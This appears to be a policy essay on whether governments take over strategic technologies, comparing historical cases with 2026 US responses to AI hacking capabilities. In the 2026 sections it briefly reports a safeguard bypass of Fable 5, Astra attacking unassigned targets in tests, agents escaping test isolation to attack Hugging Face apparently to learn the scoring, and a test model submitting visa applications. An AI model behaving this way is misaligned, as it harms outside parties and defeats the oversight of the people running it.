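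Keith Brueckner, a physicist at the University of California, gave KMS its idea. He had consulted for Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory, so he knew how a hydrogen bomb worked. After the AEC sent him to a fusion conference in the Soviet Union in 1968, he ran a computer model of a laser striking a pellet. He told the historian Alex Wellerstein that he had expected the laser to vaporize the surface (*Interview of Keith Brueckner*, 2008). In the model, the resulting pressure also crushed the rest of the pellet, which gave off many neutrons, a sign of fusion.

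In October 1969 Brueckner told the government what he had found, and officials ordered him and Keeve Siegel, the head of KMS, to stop work immediately. Scienceline's *The twisted tale of laser fusion* (2015), which reports a lecture by Wellerstein, describes a bitter fight in which officials threatened Brueckner with jail for possessing weapons technology and Siegel complained to newspapers that the government was silencing his company. In the interview, however, Brueckner recalled that the AEC had been strict but reasonable, and that its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, had let them continue after a delay of a few months. Wellerstein noted that letters from the time give a different impression. The letters are probably better evidence than a memory almost forty years old.

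KMS continued its work under a contract in which the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) paid it nothing. The company accepted the agency's secrecy rules in return for permission to work, which gave the AEC the control it had failed to get by regulation. The AEC's *Classification Bulletin WNP-35* (1970) made secret any calculation or experiment that used lasers to compress material to high density. Brueckner's papers suggest that the project was limited to American citizens who had never worked on military lasers, though he didn't remember this. The AEC's *Laser Classification Panel* (1971) described KMS as apparently content with its contract. The owners kept the company, raised money from investors including Burmah Oil, and employed about 40 scientists.

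The government then damaged the company's position by letting its own laboratory publish. Livermore had begun studying laser fusion in secret around 1960. In May 1972 officials let Livermore's John Nuckolls speak about it in public, and in September he published an outline of the method in *Nature*. Brueckner's patent applications had helped prompt this release, according to Inverse. Other researchers could now develop the idea, and KMS lost most of its advantage. Brueckner resented that Nuckolls could publish things the AEC had forbidden Brueckner to say. The agency controlled both what the company could publish and when its main competitor could speak. A developer that confides in a government with a rival project takes the same risk.

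On 13 May 1974 KMS announced that it had imploded pellets with lasers and detected what it believed were fusion neutrons (Physics Today, *KMS claims thermonuclear neutrons from laser implosion*, 1974). Brueckner recalled that visitors from Livermore were amazed. But the pellets came nowhere near producing useful energy. His model had assumed perfectly even compression, and he had expected about a kilojoule of laser energy to be enough, but the true figure was roughly a thousand times higher. Brueckner left the company that year. In 1975 Siegel had a fatal stroke while asking a congressional committee for support. KMS survived as a government contractor, and Congress's auditors found that it had met the terms of its contracts (GAO, *The Participation of KMS Fusion, Inc*, 1978).

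The government never took over KMS, but it had little reason to. The company spent its own money, followed the AEC's rules and achieved much less than it had promised. Nobody knows what the AEC would have done if KMS had built a working fusion reactor, which is the question most relevant to a successful AGI project.

### Cryptography in the 1970s

In 1976 Stanford researchers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way for two people who had never met to agree on a secret key over a line that others could overhear. The next year three researchers at MIT turned the idea, called public-key cryptography, into a practical system. Until then, the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had cryptography almost to itself in the United States. British government cryptographers had already invented the same methods and kept them secret, but the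 Americans found them independently.

In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society that published cryptography research. He warned that academics who discussed their work might be breaking arms export laws. A Senate committee later concluded that Meyer had acted on his own initiative, as a member of the IEEE. Hellman still spoke at a conference that October, but on legal advice he presented his students' papers for them.

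The NSA itself acted in April 1978, when it obtained secrecy orders on two inventions, neither of which used public keys. One was a cipher for protecting computers, devised by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. The order required him to list everyone who had received a technical report on the cipher, which his department may already have sent to anyone who asked. Newspapers reported the story, and the government withdrew the order within two months. Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, called it a bureaucratic error by middle managers, because the material had already appeared in print.

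The other invention was a voice scrambler, costing about $100, for telephones and radios. According to Time, the NSA first offered the inventors research contracts and then consulting work, and they refused both. The agency's staff were divided over whether to suppress the device. Vumetric's *Newly Declassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021) quotes an internal history in which a senior official argued that so much similar technology was already public that it was "too late to try to close the door". Inman asked for the order anyway, because he preferred to err on the side of national security.

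This order lasted about six months. One inventor, Carl Nicolai, told the press that the NSA wanted to keep bugging people's telephones. Inman later complained that the inventors' publicist had called on the same day as their lawyer, who was calling about the order, and that the publicist hoped to use the NSA's interest to sell the scrambler. The inventors got their patent in 1980.

A secrecy order works best on someone who has another reason to obey, such as a defence contractor that wants more contracts. Davida and Nicolai had no such reason, and publicity made the orders embarrassing. The orders also came too late to affect the most important work, which Diffie, Hellman and the MIT group had already published. Stanford and MIT later patented the public-key methods. Inman told reporters that Davida would never have received an order if he had published in an academic journal instead of seeking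 a patent.

The NSA then tried to fund some of the research itself. In August 1980 the National Science Foundation told Leonard Adleman, one of the MIT group, that it would not pay for certain parts of a project for which he had requested a grant. Inman called the next day to explain that the NSA wanted to fund those parts. Adleman refused, partly because he feared that the agency might later classify his work and cut off his funding if he objected.

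Inman wanted legal authority over cryptography like the AEC's authority over nuclear research, but Congress never gave it to him. In 1981 a group of academics and officials settled on voluntary review, in which researchers could send papers to the NSA before publication and were free to ignore its advice. Davida, who belonged to the group, dissented. The government had more success controlling products than papers, because it could still block companies from exporting strong encryption, and it kept those controls strict until 2000.

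### Radio, 1917–20

The US government took over private radio stations in 1917. Navies had known for years that long-distance radio was possible, because Guglielmo Marconi had reported receiving a signal across the Atlantic in December 1901. Until the takeover, the government mostly bought equipment, built its own stations and licensed private ones. When the United States entered the First World War that April, President Wilson ordered the Navy to take over the commercial stations it needed and close the rest. A 1912 law allowed this in wartime and promised the owners compensation.

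The war prompted the takeover, which came more than fifteen years after radio was shown to work. Later in the same war the government took control of the railways and the telephone system, neither of which was a new technology. Secrecy could not have helped the station owners, because they sold their services openly and the Navy knew where their aerials were.

Before the Navy took control of radio, no company could legally build the best possible set because different firms owned the patents on different parts. The Navy told its suppliers to ignore the patents and promised to cover any claims. After the armistice, Navy Secretary Josephus Daniels asked Congress for a permanent naval monopoly on radio. Companies and amateur operators objected, and the bill died in committee. The Navy gave up the commercial stations in March 1920.

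American Marconi had been the largest private operator, but it did not regain that position. A British company controlled it, and naval officers feared that Britain would dominate radio as it already dominated undersea cables. When the British company tried to buy powerful transmitters from General Electric in 1919, the officers persuaded General Electric to refuse and to create an American company, the Radio Corporation of America (RCA). RCA then acquired American Marconi's business. RCA limited foreigners to a fifth of its shares and let a government representative attend its board meetings.

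The Navy's wartime control was a seizure, though it had a legal basis that Truman lacked when he took the steel mills. The formation of RCA was closer to a merger under pressure. American Marconi's shareholders received shares in the new company, but they could see that the government would not let a British-controlled firm run American radio. In peacetime the government got the result it wanted without owning the industry, and it seems to have cared more about the owners' nationality than about owning the stations itself.

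### Leung's comparison

These cases followed different timetables. In her Oxford doctoral thesis, *Who will govern artificial intelligence?*, Leung (2019) looks for a common pattern in the American history of aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography. She calls these strategic general purpose technologies, meaning ones that could produce enormous wealth and also affect national security. In her model, each technology emerges, grows commercially and finally becomes the subject of a contest over who controls it.

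The state begins by supporting research and industry, and comes to depend on companies for the best products. As the technology matures, the state tries to stop companies and researchers from passing knowledge and products to foreign adversaries. For AI, Leung predicted that state control would grow gradually, through tools such as export restrictions, and that researchers would lose influence.

Cryptography fits Leung's model reasonably well. She dates its emergence to the 1970s and the start of the contest over control to 1991, some fifteen years after Diffie and Hellman's paper. Laser fusion and the bomb do not fit the model. The AEC imposed secrecy on laser fusion from the beginning, before KMS had anything to sell, and the wartime state took charge of the bomb before an industry existed. This is possibly because officials already connected uranium and fusion with weapons, while the military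 value of most technologies becomes clear only slowly. If so, a developer whose first convincing demonstration looks like a weapon should expect a faster response than the model implies.

Her sample is also limited to three technologies that became important, all in the United States. Other countries may act differently.

| | Fission | Laser fusion | Cryptography | Radio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What people revealed | That a chain reaction was possible | A calculation, and later some fusion neutrons | Working methods | A working service |
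| To whom | Other physicists, then the President | The AEC, then the press | Everyone | Everyone |
| How long the state took | Over three years to launch a full project | Almost no time to order a halt, some months to agree terms | Under two years to issue secrecy orders | More than fifteen years, until war came |
| What the state took | Patents, control of publication and, after the war, a monopoly | Control over what the company could publish | Two patents for a few months, then advance sight of some papers | The stations, for about three years |
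| What secrecy achieved | It hid the project from Congress but not from Moscow, and may have misled Germany about graphite | It tied down the company more than its government rival | Very little | Nothing |

### The cases nobody remembers

People who expect a government to take over AGI usually mention the Manhattan Project, which is famous partly because it was so extreme. Hardly anyone writes about a technology that alarmed a few officials and then went on sale. As an invented example, suppose 100 new technologies alarmed a government over a century and it took over ten of them. If historians describe nine of those ten but only nine of the other 90, half of the 18 cases they describe will be takeovers, although the government took over only 10 per cent of the technologies that alarmed it.

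The U.S. government left genetic engineering in private hands. In 1974 leading biologists publicly warned that combining genes from different organisms might be dangerous, and asked colleagues to suspend some experiments. The government responded with safety guidelines for the research it funded. Bills for stricter control failed in Congress, and private companies built an industry around the technology.

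Patent records show roughly how often officials inspect an invention and then leave it alone. According to the House Committee, the Patent Office received 107,409 applications in the 1979 fiscal year and let defence agencies inspect 4,829 of them. It issued 243 new secrecy orders, 200 of them on applications that already carried security markings, mostly from the government and its contractors. The other 43 covered inventions that arrived unmarked, fewer than one for every hundred applications the agencies could inspect. Official interest in an invention therefore seldom led to even a secrecy order, which is a mild form of control. But most of these inventions mattered far less than AGI would, so the rate is no guide to how officials would treat AGI.

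Selection bias also hides cases in the other direction, because a government that takes control quietly leaves little evidence for historians to find. In 1948 the inventor David Pelton Moore let the Navy test a rubber-based explosive that he hoped to sell as a rocket propellant. The Navy ordered none. In 1956 a secrecy order ended his negotiations with a miners' union that had planned to finance production. Moore learned many years later that the test had gone well and that the classified results had reached 43 government laboratories and contractors. In 1980, at the age of 102, he was still suing for compensation.

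Officials have also told other private researchers that their work was secret. When the Federation of American Scientists asked about such cases, the Energy Department's head of classification recalled at least one other offhand, which involved using lasers to separate isotopes. He added that the department had long approached private companies whose work might need review. Outsiders have no reliable count of these approaches.

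The famous cases therefore probably exaggerate how often a government takes a whole technology and understate how often it restricts what inventors may say or sell, since many such restrictions have been forgotten. The list of inventions behind the earlier base rates avoids part of this problem because it includes technologies based on their importance, whether or not a state had controlled them, though it would still miss secret controls. The cases are too few to do more than suggest a link between war and outright seizure, but that link gives a developer better reason to watch for an international crisis than to assume that a demonstration alone will prompt the state to intervene.

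## What governments did in 2026 after developers disclosed dangerous capabilities and incidents

In 2026 the US government had to respond to AI itself, after developers announced that their models could break into computer systems and one developer admitted that its agents had done so. This is only a partial test of the takeover prediction, because the announcements concerned hacking, not a system that could do nearly all cognitive work. But militaries and intelligence agencies care a great deal about hacking, so any officials inclined to take over a developer had a reason to begin.

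### Mythos Preview and the June order

In April, Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview model had advanced hacking skills. The model drew sustained attention from Wall Street and government officials, according to Mint's *Anthropic ‘abruptly’ disables Fable 5, Mythos 5*. Anthropic said it did not intend to release the model generally, and gave it only to selected organisations through its cybersecurity programme, Project Glasswing. The company had therefore disclosed the capability but not the method or the weights, and had restricted access before anyone ordered it to.

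Officials began working on a response within weeks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), dated 30 June, says the company had spent ten weeks working with the government on the approach that became an executive order, which puts the start at about 21 April. President Trump abandoned a planned signing on 21 May, reportedly because David Sacks objected, then signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. If that report is right, Sacks's objection delayed the order by less than two weeks, though it may also have softened the text.

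The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) prints the order in full. It gave agencies 60 days to set up the following arrangement:

- Officials develop classified benchmarks for how well a model can hack. The director of the NSA uses them to decide, after consulting other officials, which models count as "covered frontier models".
- A developer can ask whether a model it is still building would qualify.
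- If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "other trusted partners".
- The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly so that companies running critical infrastructure can repair their systems first.

All of this is voluntary, and the order expressly claims no authority to require a licence, preclearance or permit to develop or release a model.

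The 30 days end when the developer shares the model with its first partners, which may be long before its public release. Officials could therefore see a model earlier than they would under a rule tied to public release. But the order sets no deadline for a company to come forward if it shares its model with nobody. The benchmarks also measure only hacking, so an AI that did the work of a whole research staff would be covered only if it was also good at attacking computers. It probably would be, but officials would then be testing its hacking ability when they should be testing its ability to do research.

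The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies other gaps. Developers might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, and the review might be too short to find the risks. Companies that do take part may face probing questions about a model's architecture and training data, so a developer that meant to disclose only capabilities could end up disclosing methods. Federal systems that hold such details would also be a target for hackers, so a developer that briefs the government privately is relying on the government's security.

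Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum directing the national security agencies to make the most advanced frontier models broadly available to their staff and to work with companies on protecting data centres. Aschenbrenner had treated security and defence as reasons for the state to take command. At least for the models of 2026, the administration addressed both by acting as the companies' customer and security adviser.

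### Why Fable 5 disappeared for 18 days

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released two new versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, went to the public, while Mythos 5, which had fewer, went to a small number of Glasswing partners. On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter barred all foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff, from using either model and gave no specific details of the security concern.

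Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The government therefore caused the suspension, although its letter did not mention American users. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter.

A report by researchers at Amazon, which offers Anthropic's models to its cloud customers, prompted this. The researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes a "frenzied process" inside the administration after Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the information on.

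Anthropic thought the report showed very little. It tested other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, and said they could find the same flaws. It also said that every model it tried could write the same exploit, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, but its claims were specific enough for other researchers to check.

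Some of the government's reasons remain unclear. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, points out that nobody had published the letter and that most accounts came from people with something at stake. One report, based on a single source, said officials also feared that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might copy it. Anthropic said nobody had raised this with the company. If the report is true, officials responded by requiring a licence when they believed they faced something close to the theft that Aschenbrenner expected to set off a takeover.

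On 26 June, Commerce restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of American organisations and for Anthropic's foreign employees. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and customers got Fable 5 back the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time. It also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before.

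The company also promised to give officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on those models. It would assign engineers to help with the tests, provide computing power for government research, and share its reports on attackers before publishing them. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had also agreed to work on "protocols and standards" for future models. They call the episode the most significant American intervention in an AI company's operations up to then.

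This was still far from seizure. For 18 days the government had a veto over who could use the two models, but Anthropic kept the weights and continued to run the company. The ban on foreign employees came closest to control over the work itself, because it kept some staff away from the company's newest model for two weeks. A similar ban lasting a year could seriously damage a lab without anyone taking a stake in it.

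The Commerce Department had not previously treated giving someone access to a model as an export. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* explains that the letter relied on a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and a rule against diverting products to foreign military intelligence. Egan (2026), a former legal adviser to the National Security Council, describes the controls as "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Because Anthropic complied and negotiated, the government got its concessions without having to defend its interpretation of the law in court.

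Before the launch, Anthropic had worked with the US government to test Fable 5's safeguards, and it had been helping to shape the June order since April. Neither prevented a ban with immediate effect, which is discouraging for a developer deciding whether to confide in officials. However, Anthropic was also suing the Pentagon at the time, which probably counted against it. A developer on better terms with the administration might have been warned first.

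Keeping the model's abilities secret would not have helped Anthropic either, since any customer or business partner could report what it found. A company can prevent such reports only by not releasing the system, and the episode made that option more attractive. A model used only by a company's American staff has no foreign users, so the 30-day window never begins.

### From a voluntary framework to something like a licence

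On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI announced that it would first release its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Ghaffary and Eastland report Sam Altman as saying that the administration had approved the partners, but in the announcement, which Mondaq quotes, OpenAI said only that it had shared their participation with the government. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the limited release a short-term step and warned that such oversight "should not become the long-term default".

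Four days later, Lutnick wrote on X that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Trump's order had disclaimed any approval system four weeks earlier. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) described the result as an "ad hoc regulatory environment".

The voluntary framework that the order called for did little to clear this up. Officials presented it to a handful of companies in August but did not publish it. Conner (2026) called the framework a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal site Lawfare. He noted that outsiders still couldn't tell which models it covers, who may see it, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

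The label fits what had happened since June. A licence is permission that a company needs because it would be penalised for acting without it. The order itself contains no penalty, but every developer had watched Anthropic lose its best product in one evening. Emil Michael later made the threat explicit when he said the government would probably use export controls again on a company that didn't cooperate. A developer that skips the voluntary review therefore takes a risk that most boards would refuse, particularly at a company like Anthropic, which was valued at $965 billion and had filed to go public eleven days before the letter arrived.

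In June, Hoefer expected something like this. He argued that each enforcement decision becomes a precedent, and that precedents can add up to a rule before anyone has set out to write one. A licensing law would at least tell developers which models need permission and how long officials may take, and it would normally let them appeal. Under an unpublished framework, developers have to ask officials what the rules are, which favours the few companies that officials already talk to. Anthropic said in its June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

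Conner's question about foreign governments matters because most of them depend on what American companies choose to tell them. Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. If the framework restricts that kind of sharing, allied governments will learn about a new capability later than Washington does. OpenAI was already late in notifying Australia of a breach involving Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

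### Astra and the attack on Hugging Face

On 1 September, OpenAI itself announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical" for hacking, the highest threshold in its safety policy. This was a much more alarming disclosure than Amazon's report about Fable 5. The US government had already examined Astra under the voluntary framework, and OpenAI began releasing it two days after the announcement, keeping its full hacking abilities for a small group of testers. The British government also tested Astra. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that, with OpenAI's safeguards switched off, a pre-release version attacked targets it had not been told to attack in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs.

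The US government suspended a model over what may have been a trivial flaw, but allowed the release of one that its maker had called critically dangerous. The most natural explanation is that the June case surprised officials and the September case did not. By September they had a procedure, OpenAI had followed it, and the public version of its model refused advanced hacking requests. Two cases can't establish this, and the administration's bad relations with Anthropic could explain the difference just as well. Still, a prediction based only on the size of the capability would have been wrong in both cases.

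Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, disclosed on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. Four days later, OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. The agents had been taking a hacking test and were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to understand how the test was scored (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

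In this incident, AI systems attacked a real company without being instructed to, which is close to the frightening demonstration that Aschenbrenner had in mind. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). At the end of that month, the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it was investigating the leading labs, but Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that the investigation had started before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. OpenAI itself took the strictest immediate measure, suspending some of its training for two weeks in August.

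Hugging Face made the attack public before OpenAI knew it had anything to keep secret. A developer whose agents can reach the internet may therefore be unable to keep a dangerous capability secret, even if few people know about it, because the first evidence may appear on someone else's computers.

### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft, which supply much of the industry's computing power, did not sign.

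Trump signed an executive order on superintelligence the same day. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. But Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was also considering whether to give the agreement legal force.

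On 4 October, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the task force is supposed to consult consumers, religious organisations and infrastructure companies as well as AI developers.

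The president has adopted the word "superintelligence" and put the head of the intelligence agencies in charge of it, which someone who expects a takeover could reasonably find ominous. The task force's work is much less dramatic. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that it adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, until around 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. The members agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and keeping models under control. They did not discuss any new laws or rules.

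Emil Michael, who is also a senior Pentagon official, is to build a system for labs to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Officials would learn more about danger than about feasibility from these warnings, as they would from California's risk summaries. In the week of the meeting, the Force's leaders told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". Their first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The leaders had no new rules to enforce, so they would have to rely on existing powers if a company ignored them. The June letter showed how broadly the government could use one of those powers.

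The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* says the task force's functions include coordinating investigations and advising on proposals that promote superintelligence "without burdensome regulation". The task force's founding memorandum also mentions misuse by companies, but it is mostly about protecting American AI from foreign spies and criminals, which treats the developers as valuable and in need of protection.

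On 3 December, the administration held its latest meeting with the companies that signed the Accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the deadlines they agreed on. By 31 December, each company should form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum standards for its internal controls, and an independent committee of its board should aim to meet to review compliance.

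The same meeting covered cryptography, after Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased models had found a new attack on encryption. In the 1970s the NSA imposed secrecy orders in response to much less threatening work on codes. This time the White House repeated its assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". That assessment may have been right, since Anthropic's attack isn't yet practical. Officials may also have made private demands that nobody has reported.

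| What came out in 2026 | Who revealed it | What the US government did |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's hacking skills, April | Anthropic | Worked with the company and issued a voluntary testing order within two months |
| A way around Fable 5's safeguards, June | Amazon | Banned foreign users three days after launch, then relented after 18 days |
| GPT-5.6's abilities, June | OpenAI, to officials first | Asked for a limited release |
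| The attack on Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | A senator opened an inquiry in September |
| Astra's "Critical" rating, September | OpenAI | Had reviewed the model, and let the release go ahead |
| The attack on encryption, late in the year | Anthropic | Met the companies and played down the danger |

### How much 2026 can settle

The government did not take command of a project in any of these cases, and there are no reports that it tried. It moved quickly, sometimes within days, to seek early access, testing and a say in who could use a model. These cases should make us less confident that officials would ignore AI until it was too late, and also less confident that they would take over the first company with a powerful new weapon.

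People who doubt a takeover will happen can point out that the government had plenty of provocation. A company said its model had reached a critical level of danger, and AI agents attacked a real business. Officials got most of what they wanted in under three weeks with a letter from the Commerce Secretary, at no cost to the taxpayer. It is difficult to see why they would then buy a company worth nearly a trillion dollars and try to run it.

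Those who expect a takeover can reply that nobody has yet shown officials convincing evidence that superintelligence is close. A model that is very good at hacking is a security problem, and the government treated it as one. The date Aschenbrenner forecast for a state project hasn't arrived yet. The sombre mood he expected before it fits 2026 fairly well, since the year ended with an intelligence chief running a Super Intelligence Force.

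I think the second group is right that 2026 provides little evidence about their version of the claim, which is that a government will seize AGI once the evidence is decisive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone began the year giving this view a 30 per cent chance of being true. A year without a takeover was about 95 per cent likely if the view is true, because the decisive evidence had not arrived, and about 99 per cent likely if the sceptical view is true. Seeing no takeover should therefore lower the 30 per cent to about 29. The year is stronger evidence against the cruder view that a government will seize any AI with serious military value. If a year without a takeover was only 40 per cent likely under that view, the same starting estimate of 30 per cent should fall to about 15.

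The events of 2026 are better evidence about the steps before a takeover. Officials acted on a capability without waiting for Congress, and they stretched an old power to cover a new situation. Their willingness to do both makes seizure more feasible than it looked in 2025. But the government now also has a working alternative, with auditors, reporting channels and early access. Officials who learn of a much more capable system can start with these instead of a takeover, and the companies will have practice offering concessions.

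A better test of the prediction would be a credible disclosure, believed by officials, that an internal model could do the work of a lab's research staff. Nearly everything the government built in 2026 depends on a release or an accident, so officials might not receive that disclosure unless the company volunteered it. If the Super Intelligence Force ends its 120 days by asking for regular access to unreleased models, officials will be much more likely to see such evidence, and the prediction will be tested in the way its supporters intend.

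## When governments coerced AI companies, and what set them off

American officials coerced AI companies, or reportedly considered doing so, at least three times in 2026. Only the June restrictions on Fable 5 followed evidence of what a model could do. In February the Pentagon punished Anthropic after the company refused contract terms, and in November officials reportedly discussed threatening the chipmaker Nvidia over who should run the company.

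### The two uses Anthropic would not allow

American defence and intelligence agencies had been using Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The facts of the dispute come mostly from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic had received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Under its terms, the military could use Claude for foreign intelligence and offensive hacking, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing those limits and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

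In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing a wider deployment, and the Pentagon asked for the right to "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to include an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services, so an exception for Anthropic would have broken department policy.

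In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (the administration's name for the Defense Department), Amodei (2026) gave a different reason for each limit. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and he feared that AI could assemble them into a complete picture of anyone's life. He objected to fully autonomous weapons because he considered current models too unreliable. He thought such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and had offered to help the Pentagon with the research.

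The Pentagon's side also had a serious argument. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that a supplier the military depends on creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful uses. A commander under attack could hardly wait for a supplier's permission, yet Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the military would have to call the company for permission to make an exception.

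### From ultimatum to blacklist

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said he had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's business partners, or use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

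Amodei called these threats contradictory because one treated Claude as a danger and the other treated it as essential. They were consistent as bargaining tactics, since both made refusal worse for the company. But a DPA order would have given the military the model it wanted, while the blacklist took the model away. Hegseth could do without Claude because he had other suppliers.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain designation and barred anyone who did business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic.

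The formal letter, which arrived on 4 March, was narrower than the announcements. It covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts, as Amodei (2026) pointed out in *Where things stand with the Department of War*. But the announcements had already frightened customers. More than a hundred businesses contacted Anthropic with doubts, and the company estimated that the full measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

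The Pentagon never invoked the DPA, and nobody tried to take the weights or replace the management. On the morning of 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### What the judges thought had provoked it

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and on 27 August ruled for the company on most of its claims. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing them in public, and that they had given it no chance to respond beforehand.

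Judge Lin based her finding about motive largely on timing. The Pentagon had accepted the same restrictions for two years. Nobody had raised a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public, and the punishment came the day after Amodei's statement. In his four-page memo justifying the designation, Michael complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also found that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model after delivering it. She rejected one of the company's broader arguments, that the president's order had violated the separation of powers.

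The appeals court in Washington, however, refused in April to suspend the other designation because it did not want judges managing the military's AI supply during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions, but held that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The company trains restrictions into Claude, so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a future version would refuse tasks the military considered authorized.

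Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her view that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

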